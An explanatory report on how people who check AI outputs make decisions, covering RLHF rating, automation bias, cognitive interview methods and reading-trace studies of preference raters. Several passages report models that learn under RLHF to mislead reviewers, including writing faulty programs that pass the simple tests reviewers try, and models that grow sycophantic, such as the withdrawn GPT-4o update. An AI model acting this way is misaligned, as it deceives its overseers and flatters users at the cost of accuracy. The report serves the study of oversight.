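# How Human Reviewers Decide When They Check AI Outputs

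## Who checks AI outputs and why their decisions are studied

Companies, hospitals and public bodies that use artificial intelligence (AI) ask people to check its outputs. A paid rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. A programmer approves or rejects code from an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. A radiologist accepts or overrules a mark that software has placed on a scan. In this report, a reviewer is anyone who judges an AI output or an item that a machine has flagged. Some of their decisions affect only the item being checked, while others become training data and shape how the next version of the system behaves. Researchers study which features reviewers take as signs of quality, which parts they skip and how sure they are when they are wrong.

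### The main kinds of reviewer

Preference raters leave less of a record than other reviewers do. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Raters are usually paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, but ordinary users also act as raters when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. According to Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, every public preference dataset contains at least the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the available datasets often include timestamps and sometimes an identifier for the rater, but seldom anything about time on task, breaks or workload.

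People who check an agent's work have more to look at. They see the finished product, such as a booking or a change to a program, and often an agent trace, which is the displayed record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. They accept the work, repair it or send it back. Moderators see a flagged post, image or video and apply a written policy to decide whether it stays up. The same person may do both moderation and preference rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that workers can rotate between safety labelling and ranking under one vendor.

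Clinicians review a patient's scan or record alongside the software's mark, score or draft text, then make a diagnosis, refer the patient or sign off. Auditors look for misconduct by the AI system itself. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a process in which automated filters flag suspicious activity and a person confirms or dismisses the alarm before anyone takes a major step.

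### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments to train a language model in stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of its outputs. The developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

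The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that raters noticed it.

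Raters make many mistakes, but most of those that are independent of one another do little harm. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of records from four public datasets and trained reward models on the result. They report almost no loss until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. This slightly overstates the models' robustness. At 30 per cent, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90 per cent of their peak accuracy, but one kept only 79 per cent. The random flips pulled the predicted probabilities towards one half but rarely changed which answer scored higher. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar results. With a quarter of the labels random, a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark, close to its result on clean labels. With half of them random, it scored 0.757, where chance is about 0.5.

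Averaging raters' judgments works because independent errors tend to cancel out. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better answer, the majority is right about 98 times in 100. But if the worse answer is fluent and confident, and each rater has a 60 per cent chance of picking it instead, the majority is wrong just as often, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

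The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors that raters share, including a preference for longer answers, which look more helpful, and for fluent answers that are wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters' inconsistencies vary with the framing of the prompt and the type of content, which chance alone would not produce. Giving each annotator a separate term in the statistical model would not correct shared errors, because such a term can only pick out a rater who differs from the rest. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions could bias raters in the same direction, which checks of agreement between raters would miss, and they present a plan for testing this.

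Training can then enlarge the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that does not, let r be the learned reward, and let β be the strength of the optimisation. When β is small, training changes the rate of sycophantic answers by approximately

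β · Cov(g, r),

where the covariance runs over the answers the model gave before this stage. In plain terms, if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, the model will agree more. The size of the shift also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with: one that hardly ever endorses falsehoods has little for training to amplify. Under strong optimisation the average no longer settles the direction, because a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can outweigh all the others. When the authors ran computational experiments, gaps in reward were common and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

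*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects reviewers' decisions. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. After RLHF the model was barely more accurate, yet the readers approved its answers more often. With a reward model that imitated human judgements of the same task, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The exact numbers may not carry over, because the models were small by the standards of 2026 and the time limits were tight, but the direction of the effect matches what the theory predicts.

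It also has a parallel in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to a combination of adjustments, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a trial liked it. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

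Developers train models with rewards based on human verdicts and on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. People still have to judge outputs that no automatic check covers, though *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports the view that human preference data will matter less as automatic checks spread.

### Scalable oversight and the call for social scientists

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. UK AISI gives the example of code whose behaviour a judge cannot predict from reading it. Scalable oversight methods reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that a person can make reliably, for instance by using another AI model as an assistant or having two models argue opposite sides. They all therefore assume that people can make the easier judgements, and that reviewers who lack the ability to judge something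 will not be confidently wrong about it.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments on people could test such claims. They gave four reasons why a direct human answer may be unreliable: people have cognitive and ethical biases, they lack specialist knowledge, some problems need more computation than a person can do in the time available, and some questions have answers that depend on a particular community's practices. An oversight method might overcome these limits, since judges can often check an argument they could not have produced, but it might also make judgments worse. Irving and Askell guessed that debate between AI systems would make judges above some threshold of strength more reliable and would feed weaker judges' prejudices back to them, but they acknowledged that this was intuition.

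Nobody knew whether ordinary people were above or below the threshold. Irving and Askell wanted to find out how well untrained people judge, whether training helps, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether teams do better than individuals. They also asked whether researchers could identify good judges without already knowing the right answers. This last question is difficult because oversight matters most where no answer key exists. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges do not.

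They proposed to have people play the part of the AI systems as well, since the models of 2019 could not hold a serious argument in ordinary language. Models can do that now, but the questions about the judge have become more pressing because the outputs are harder to judge.

Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) by the time it opened its research fund, the Alignment Project, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The project's cognitive science agenda draws explicitly on the 2019 paper. It starts from a model that knows more about the task than its human raters, but whose training depends on their judgements. The quality of the model's outputs can be known in principle, but perhaps not immediately. UK AISI is concerned about systematic error, which it says is likely to come from idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention,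 cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots.

Several questions in UK AISI's agenda concern how raters make individual judgements. One is whether people who judge AI outputs divide their time well, which means deciding quickly on very easy items and on very hard ones, where extra time helps little, and spending the effort on those in between. Another is whether raters can use surface signs of expertise. A listener without expert knowledge can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness, and the agenda raises the possibility that AI outputs offer similar signals. The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that these signals would be reliable, because once raters reward a cue, training teaches the model to produce it whether or not the answer is right.

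Auditors, by contrast, must stay attentive to catch a rare failure, often in unfamiliar code, when nearly everything they see is harmless. UK AISI wants trials that measure the effect of this imbalance and look for ways to reduce it.

Funding followed the agenda, but not steadily. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. Total funding was £27 million, and the fields included cognitive science. At the time, the institute expected a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

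### Overreliance, automation bias and complacency

The difficulty auditors face long predates language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers had automated the routine work and left an operator to watch for trouble. Citing Mackworth's 1950 report on vigilance studies, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

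Bainbridge saw a further irony. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of them to accept. She concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task." Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the same situation in some areas of AI-based medical diagnosis, where the experts who supervise the system are the same ones whose mistakes it is meant to overcome.

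Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has since given separate names to overreliance and automation bias. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling, since a reviewer may distrust a system and still accept its answer to save time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

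Complacency is failing to monitor a system closely enough because it seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A radiologist who barely looks at an unmarked scan because the software has been right all month is complacent. One who sees a shadow and dismisses it because the software gave it a low score shows automation bias. In either case, signing off a wrong result from the software is overreliance.

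The two radiologists would get the same accuracy score, which counts how many verdicts match a known right answer. Process research examines why reviewers fail, which the score doesn't show. The reason matters because a more prominent warning might help the first radiologist and do nothing for the second. According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including their attention), and the intention to do the job. A missed error can come from a gap in any of these.

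Wen and colleagues had some evidence of this kind for their programming task, in which ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. In a pilot study, such reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The researchers therefore based the training reward on the two simplest tests available for each problem, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests its reviewers were likely to try. After RLHF, the students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. The error rate alone could not have shown that harder tests were a possible remedy.

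Methods for studying how reviewers decide include think-aloud, in which reviewers say what they are thinking as they work, and cognitive task analysis, which uses interviews and observations to map the knowledge behind a skilled decision. Irving and Askell discovered the need for such methods by accident. In an informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a technical question before a layperson, one arguing honestly and the other lying, and the layperson chose the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question from the start, but the honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. For the next trial, the researchers let the judge ask questions.

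## Methods for finding out how a reviewer decides

Researchers can listen to a reviewer at work, interview the reviewer afterwards, or record where the reviewer looked and clicked. Psychologists developed most of these methods before language models existed, to study chess players, fire commanders, nurses and others. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking.

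### Thinking aloud

The manual *The Think Aloud Method* covers how to run a think-aloud study, including the instructions, warm-up, prompting, recording and transcription. During the task, the researcher stays almost silent, saying only something like "keep talking" if the reviewer stops speaking. Researchers have collected the resulting transcripts, known as protocols, from many kinds of people, including examiners as they marked.

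Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out the theory behind the think-aloud method in *Verbal Reports as Data*. People can voice whatever is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time, perhaps four. Thoughts already in words come out directly, while images must first be put into words, which may slow the work slightly but should not change its course. Asking for reasons does change it, because people must come up with thoughts that the task alone would not have prompted. Asking for one type of thought also changes it, as in driving experiments where people had to call out every hazard they saw. A reviewer who thinks aloud is still doing the ordinary job, but one who must explain every error may look harder for errors than usual.

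The theory also predicts what a protocol will leave out. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 can report intermediate results such as 315, but someone who adds 3 and 4 has no steps to report. With practice, more of a job becomes like the addition, so protocols are least detailed where a reviewer is most skilled. People also fall silent when the work becomes difficult. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If a reviewer never mentions a citation, we can't tell from the protocol alone whether the reviewer looked at it.

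Reviewers can report their thinking during the task (concurrent reports) or afterwards (retrospective reports). Ericsson and Simon estimated that storing a new item in long-term memory takes eight to ten seconds, so a reviewer may not later recall a doubt that lasted one second. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that concurrent reports yielded more segments and more insight into the steps of a decision.

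The wording of a question also affects how reviewers answer. If a researcher asks "Did you check the date?", a reviewer can say yes without remembering doing so. "What did you check?" is better, but it still suggests that checking was expected. The strongest evidence is a reviewer mentioning the date unprompted.

To analyse a protocol, researchers split it into segments of roughly one thought each and give each segment a code from a written list, such as "checks a source" or "comments on style". A second person codes the same segments independently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

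κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of segments on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### Whether people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When people explain their behaviour, they may rely on a general theory of what usually causes such behaviour. In the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them. If this holds for AI review, a rater could choose an answer because it is longer and sincerely say they chose it because it was more accurate.

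Ericsson and Simon replied that these studies had asked the wrong questions, often too late. One asked participants why they had taken more electric shock than average. No participant had compared themselves with the average during the experiment, so they had no memory to consult and had to guess. Others asked people how they would have behaved under different conditions, or asked them to sum up their behaviour over many trials. When people report their thoughts as they occur, their reports can match their behaviour very closely. In a card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

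The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often report the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people cannot report what they never attended to, and they admitted that nobody had yet run their preferred procedure on the tasks in Nisbett and Wilson's review. For AI review, this means treating written justifications with caution, because a question such as "Why did you prefer this answer?" encourages the kind of theorising that Nisbett and Wilson described. To find out whether an answer's length influences raters, researchers need to vary the length and see whether the verdicts change.

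Another worry is that talking changes the thinking. Smagorinsky held that putting thoughts into speech develops them further. Ericsson and Simon (1998) replied in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, contrasting thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking. The best evidence is a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) of 94 comparisons between people who spoke while working and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. On average, thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and every kind of speaking tended to slow the work.

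Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even if its average effect is near zero. In one experiment with four dissimilar tasks, it changed accuracy on two of them, simple addition and a choice between gambles. When participants instead described their thinking afterward, they forgot or fabricated a substantial amount on all four tasks. A careful study of reviewers therefore includes a group that works in silence, especially when reviewers normally have only seconds per item.

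### The critical decision method

Thinking aloud requires a task that researchers can schedule, and a fire commander is unlikely to narrate decisions during a fire. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe an alternative, the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an expert back through one real incident. The method comes from naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure and uncertainty.

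The interviewer and the expert first choose an incident, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. Routine cases reveal little because experts handle them automatically. The expert then tells the whole story with few interruptions. Next, the two of them build a timeline that shows the order and length of events and the information available at each point. The expert often draws a map too.

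The interviewer then goes back over the timeline with more specific questions, called probes. To learn how the expert understood the situation, the interviewer asks which cues mattered, what the expert expected to happen next, and when the goal changed. Other probes are about decision points, the moments when someone could have acted differently, even if the expert never considered it. The interviewer asks what other options there were, how confident the expert was in the information, what a novice might have done, and whether an earlier case came to mind. One fire commander, for example, ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard crashing into the street after its supports burned away.

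The method can uncover cues that experts cannot list when asked directly. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used it with nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it, but when asked about specific incidents they described a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

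*A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* reports using the method with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems, work that is closer to AI review. A programmer who stopped an AI agent's faulty change just before release would be a good person to interview. A preference rater would be harder to study this way, because one comparison among hundreds is seldom memorable. Klein and MacGregor also warn that vividness can bias which events an expert chooses to describe. And reviewers can't describe errors they never learned about, such as a fault in an output they approved.

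### Applied cognitive task analysis

Full cognitive task analysis takes time and trained interviewers. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) presents a shorter version for people who design training courses, mainly in the US Navy. This version consists of three interviews and a summary table.

In the first interview, the expert breaks the job into three to six steps and marks the ones that require the most skill. The resulting task diagram takes little time to make and shows the interviewer where to concentrate.

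The knowledge audit then goes through types of expertise one by one. The interviewer asks for real examples of noticing something others would miss, spotting an anomaly, seeing the big picture, or predicting how a situation will develop. For each example, the expert names the cues and strategies involved and says why a novice would find the situation hard. One question, about misleading equipment, bears directly on overreliance. It is included because experts know that equipment can mislead, whereas novices usually believe it.

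In the simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario. At each major event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, how the expert reads the situation, which cues support that reading, and what mistakes a novice might make. A paper exercise is often realistic enough. When several people work through the same scenario, the interviewer can see where experts disagree or how they differ from novices.

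Finally, the researcher combines the interviews in a cognitive demands table, which usually has columns for the difficult part of the task, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. One row from the firefighting interviews covers finding victims in a burning building. Novices sometimes mistake the sound of their own breathing for a victim's, so experienced firefighters and their partners stop, hold their breath and listen.

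Militello and colleagues tested the toolkit with graduate students, who attended about eight hours of workshops and then interviewed firefighters or naval electronic-warfare specialists. The researchers report that the students consistently gathered information about experience-based skills and turned it into accurate training materials. This is encouraging, though the researchers were testing a toolkit they had developed themselves.

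To use the toolkit on AI review, researchers have to decide who counts as an expert. Klein and MacGregor caution that rank and years of service are not always good guides to performance. A new job such as checking an agent's work may have no recognised experts. Researchers could instead give reviewers outputs containing known errors and interview those who catch the most.

### The recognition-primed decision model

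Klein and his colleagues used interviews with fire commanders to develop the recognition-primed decision model. The commanders rarely reported considering more than one option. In textbook decision analysis, by contrast, a person lists the options, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the highest total.

In the simplest version of the model, the commander recognises the situation as typical, and so has a sense of what is achievable, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what to do, and then acts. With more time, the commander first imagines carrying out the action. If it would not work, the commander adapts it or moves on to the next most typical action. Klein and MacGregor describe a commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He considered three pieces of equipment one at a time,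 without comparing them. He saw that the usual harness would not work, rejected a second option, then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it, and went ahead.

The model predicts that when an output looks like a typical good one, the reviewer will think first of approving it. The reviewer may then imagine what would happen next, such as the program running or the client reading the letter, and will approve if nothing goes wrong. The reviewer will seldom compare the cases for approval and rejection, and would search more deeply only when something violates an expectation. This would make silent defects, errors that leave an output looking complete and passing its checks, especially dangerous, because the output still matches what the reviewer expects.

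The model describes experienced people in their own field, and a crowdworker judging an unfamiliar subject may have no relevant patterns to recognise. It is also unclear how well the model fits raters who see two answers side by side, since the interface presents the options for comparison. Much of the evidence consists of what people remembered in interviews, and by Ericsson and Simon's account, commanders could easily have failed to report options they dismissed in an instant. However, researchers have found the same pattern in several other fields and tested the model in the laboratory, which makes it more credible.

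### When to trust a quick verdict

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses often meet both conditions. Stock pickers do not, because a stock's price should already reflect any public information that could predict it.

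Kahneman and Klein agreed that feeling confident is a poor guide to being right. Confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is, whatever its quality. This is a particular problem for reviewers of AI text, because language models can produce a coherent account whether or not it is true.

Most reviewers of AI outputs probably meet these conditions only in part. Programmers get quick feedback when a test fails, but a defect that the tests do not cover may surface months later or never. Clinicians may learn the outcome from a biopsy or a later scan, but often after a long delay. Preference raters may learn only whether they agreed with other raters, which could teach them to share the group's errors. Their work would then be what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment, where experience teaches the wrong lesson. His example is an early twentieth-century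 physician who kept correctly predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease.

Feedback is also uneven when reviewers hear mainly about outputs they rejected. Someone may challenge a wrong rejection, while a wrongly approved output goes out and gets no further attention. The cues reviewers rely on can also change. A new model may make different mistakes than the last one, and training can teach a model to produce whatever its reviewers reward, as Wen and colleagues found. Experience with one model might therefore make a reviewer overconfident about the next.

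A reviewer's skill can differ between parts of the same job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors, for instance, may be skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at judging signs of fraud. A lawyer may be good at spotting a wrong date in an AI summary but poor at noticing a missing exception. One remedy is to mix in outputs with known errors and tell reviewers immediately whether they caught them, but this only builds skill at catching the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

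### Gaze, mouse movements and logs

A behavioural trace is a record of what a reviewer did, such as where they looked, how they moved the mouse or which files they opened. Such records fill gaps in verbal reports. For example, people do not usually attend to their own eye movements, so they cannot report them reliably.

An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on the screen a person is looking. Software groups the readings into fixations, periods when the eye rests on one spot, and the researcher records how many fall on each region, how long they last and whether the person returns. If no fixation falls on a warning, the reviewer almost certainly did not read it. But people can look straight at an error and miss it, and a long fixation may mean interest, confusion or a wandering mind. Researchers studying programmers have recorded heart rate alongside gaze, which adds a sign of effort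 or stress but not of its cause.

Mouse tracking records the cursor's position many times a second. If a person heads for one button, swerves towards the other and then returns, the curve suggests that they were somewhat drawn to the second option. A common measure is the greatest distance between the actual path and a straight line to the chosen button. Researchers have used mouse tracking to study raters choosing between chatbot answers. The path can also bend because of the page layout or the person's habits, and it doesn't show which feature of an answer caused the hesitation. If people make up their minds before they move the mouse, the path may not curve.

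Logs are the easiest behavioural trace to collect, because they can cover thousands of reviewers without special equipment. They record clicks, tests, open documents and time spent. But a reviewer may not read an open document, and five minutes on a page may include a phone call. Logs are most informative about omissions, because a reviewer who never opened the source did not check it during that session.

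Researchers can also work backwards from the verdicts. They score each output on features such as length, number of citations and confidence of tone, then find the weights that best predict a reviewer's ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a feature and each b is its estimated weight. Such a model can predict very well. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built one for each of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from the results of a personality test. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's policy consistently. But Klein and MacGregor point out that a model can predict accurately without matching how the person actually thinks. For example, if longer answers tend to have more citations, a rater who counts citations may look like one who rewards length.

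These methods are most useful together. A log can show that a reviewer skipped a document, and an interview may reveal whether they forgot it or thought it unimportant. Researchers can also show people a replay of their own eye movements to help them remember what they were thinking.

### Reasoning inferred by a language model

Most rating datasets contain verdicts without reasons, and collecting reasons is expensive. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to supply the missing reasons. The researchers give the model an item, such as a short story, and the raters' instructions. The model generates several pieces of step-by-step reasoning, each ending in a rating. The researchers keep the first piece whose rating matches the human's and use it as a stand-in for the rater's unrecorded thinking.

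Zhang and colleagues then used the inferred reasoning to train AI raters and to write clearer rating instructions for other models. Both methods brought the AI ratings closer to human ones, and the new instructions also made models agree more with each other. These results do not show that the inferred reasoning matches what the human raters thought. Zhang and colleagues say that testing the validity of such reasoning is beyond the scope of their paper.

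Matching the rating is a weak test of the reasoning. On a five-point scale, a model that picked ratings at random would match the human at least once in ten attempts about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). People can also give the same rating for different reasons. One rater might give a story 2 out of 5 because the plot is confusing, and another because it is late and they stopped reading after a paragraph. The method would produce a literary argument in both cases.

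The problem is worst when the human rating is wrong, because the filter then removes reasoning that leads to the right answer and keeps reasoning that supports the wrong one. The model is then like the outsider Nisbett and Wilson described, who offers a plausible theory of thinking they did not witness. Researchers could test the method by recording raters as they think aloud and comparing the model's reasoning with what the raters said. Until someone does, inferred reasoning can suggest what might have influenced raters but cannot establish what they noticed, skipped or doubted.

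### An invented example: checking a contract summary

In this invented example, a company lawyer is checking an AI summary of a three-year software contract. The summary's four points are accurate, but it leaves out Schedule 2, which requires a customer who leaves early to pay the fees for the rest of the term. The lawyer thinks aloud while a log records which parts of the contract she opens.

| Segment | Lawyer's words (invented) | Code |
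|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Four points, a heading for each. Looks tidy." | Appearance |
| 2 | "Three years. Clause 2, three years, yes." | Source check |
| 3 | "Renewal, ninety days' notice. Ninety, fine." | Source check |
| 4 | "Liability, twelve months' fees. That's the usual cap." | Recognition |
| 5 | "We can leave on sixty days' notice. Clause 14, sixty." | Source check |
| 6 | "So if we want out in June, we write in April and we're done." | Mental test |
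| 7 | "Nothing odd. Pass." | Verdict |

A second coder agrees on every segment except the fourth, which he codes as a source check, so they agree on six of seven (p_o = 0.86). Given how often each coder used each code, they would agree on 31 per cent by chance (p_e = 0.31), so kappa is about 0.79. The log shows that the fourth segment was not a source check, because the lawyer never opened the liability clause and accepted that point because it looked familiar.

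Her protocol fits the recognition-primed model fairly well. She finds the summary typical, imagines acting on it and approves it without considering reasons to reject it. Her mental test fails because she pictures leaving the contract without the fee. She doesn't mention Schedule 2, which alone would prove little, but the log shows that she never opened it. If someone later asked why she approved the summary, she might say that she had checked it against the contract, which would be true of three points out of four.

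The researcher next interviews several experienced contract lawyers, using the knowledge audit and a simulation based on the same summary, and records their answers in a cognitive demands table.

| Difficult part of the task | Why it is difficult | Common errors | Cues and strategies (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing what the summary omits | Nothing on the page marks the gap | Checking only the points the summary makes | List the terms you expect before reading the summary |
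| Finding terms that change the effect of a clause | They may be in a schedule or a definition | Stopping once the number matches | Follow cross-references; look for "subject to"; read the fee schedule |
| Judging whether a familiar term is standard | Common wording feels safe | Approving it without opening the clause | Compare the full clause with the company's template |

Each row suggests a change that the researcher can test. For the first row, the researcher could give a new group of lawyers summaries with known omissions, ask half of them to list the terms they expect before they see a summary, and compare how many omissions each half catches.

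## Raters choosing between two chatbot answers

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied what raters read before choosing between two chatbot answers. They built a rating page that blurred all the text except a small window under the mouse, and used it to collect PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three people. Raters chose the more helpful answer, then picked a reason from a short list. The 300 raters were native English speakers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or 3,000 to 3,500 words of reading.

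The pairs came from the "helpful" part of a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. The researchers left out the longest tenth, and the remaining answers averaged 130 to 142 words.

### From cursor movements to reading measures

The page logged when the cursor entered and left each character, and the researchers added up the time it spent on each word. They discarded stops shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably passing through, and stops longer than four seconds, when the rater was probably distracted. The remaining stops stand in for the fixations that an eye tracker records. Word coverage is the share of words with at least one such stop. Even careful readers rarely get near 100 per cent, because people pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the".

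To measure reading paths, the researchers divided each trial into three sections: the prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. They counted a visit to a section only if it lasted at least a second. Path length is the number of moves between sections, and re-reading means returning to a section after visiting another. Someone who reads the prompt, answer A, answer B and then A again has made three moves and re-read A.

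A loop is a back-and-forth between the two answers. De Langis and colleagues say in one place that a loop requires at least one such exchange, and in another that it requires at least two. The stricter definition fits their figures better, because loops occurred only about 18 per cent of the time and re-reading was far more common.

### What raters went back to and what they skipped

Raters re-read something in 54 per cent of trials. They returned to the answer they chose in 38.4 per cent of trials, to the one they rejected in 25.4 per cent and to the prompt in 26.1 per cent. Those who re-read anything usually finished on the chosen answer (74 per cent). De Langis and colleagues suggest this was a final check before submitting, but seeing an answer last may also make people more likely to choose it. Re-reading an answer can't help a rater spot a false date unless they know the right one.

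Reading each of the three sections once takes two moves, and the average path had 2.47. If every rater had visited all three sections, the re-reading rates alone would put the average at about 2.9 or more. The average is lower either because many raters spent less than a second on one section or because the calculation leaves out some repeated moves.

Raters skipped about 22 words in the answers they rejected and 16 in those they chose, mostly towards the end. De Langis and colleagues conjecture that people recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. Alternatively, a rater might reject an answer because they stopped reading before its best part.

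One trial shows that a rater's attention is hard to interpret. A user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other began with condiments and went on to claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater spent a long time on the words about the weapon and then chose the answer that contained them.

### What an agreement of 0.25 means

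To measure how far the raters agreed, de Langis and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa it corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same ratings fell on the items at random. The scale reads like kappa's, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would produce.

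PreferRead's alpha was 0.25. Suppose raters choose each side equally often, so that two of them would disagree half the time by chance. An alpha of 0.25 then means that they disagree three-quarters as often as that, on 37.5 per cent of pairs, and agree on about 62 per cent. All three raters agree on about 44 per cent, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The researchers call this fair agreement and say it is within the usual range for subjective tasks.

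Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, and looping was more common among those who disagreed. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and took slightly longer paths (2.56 moves against 2.42). These differences are small, and the significance tests overstate the evidence for them because they treat rater pairs as independent, even though each rater belongs to two pairs on every item.

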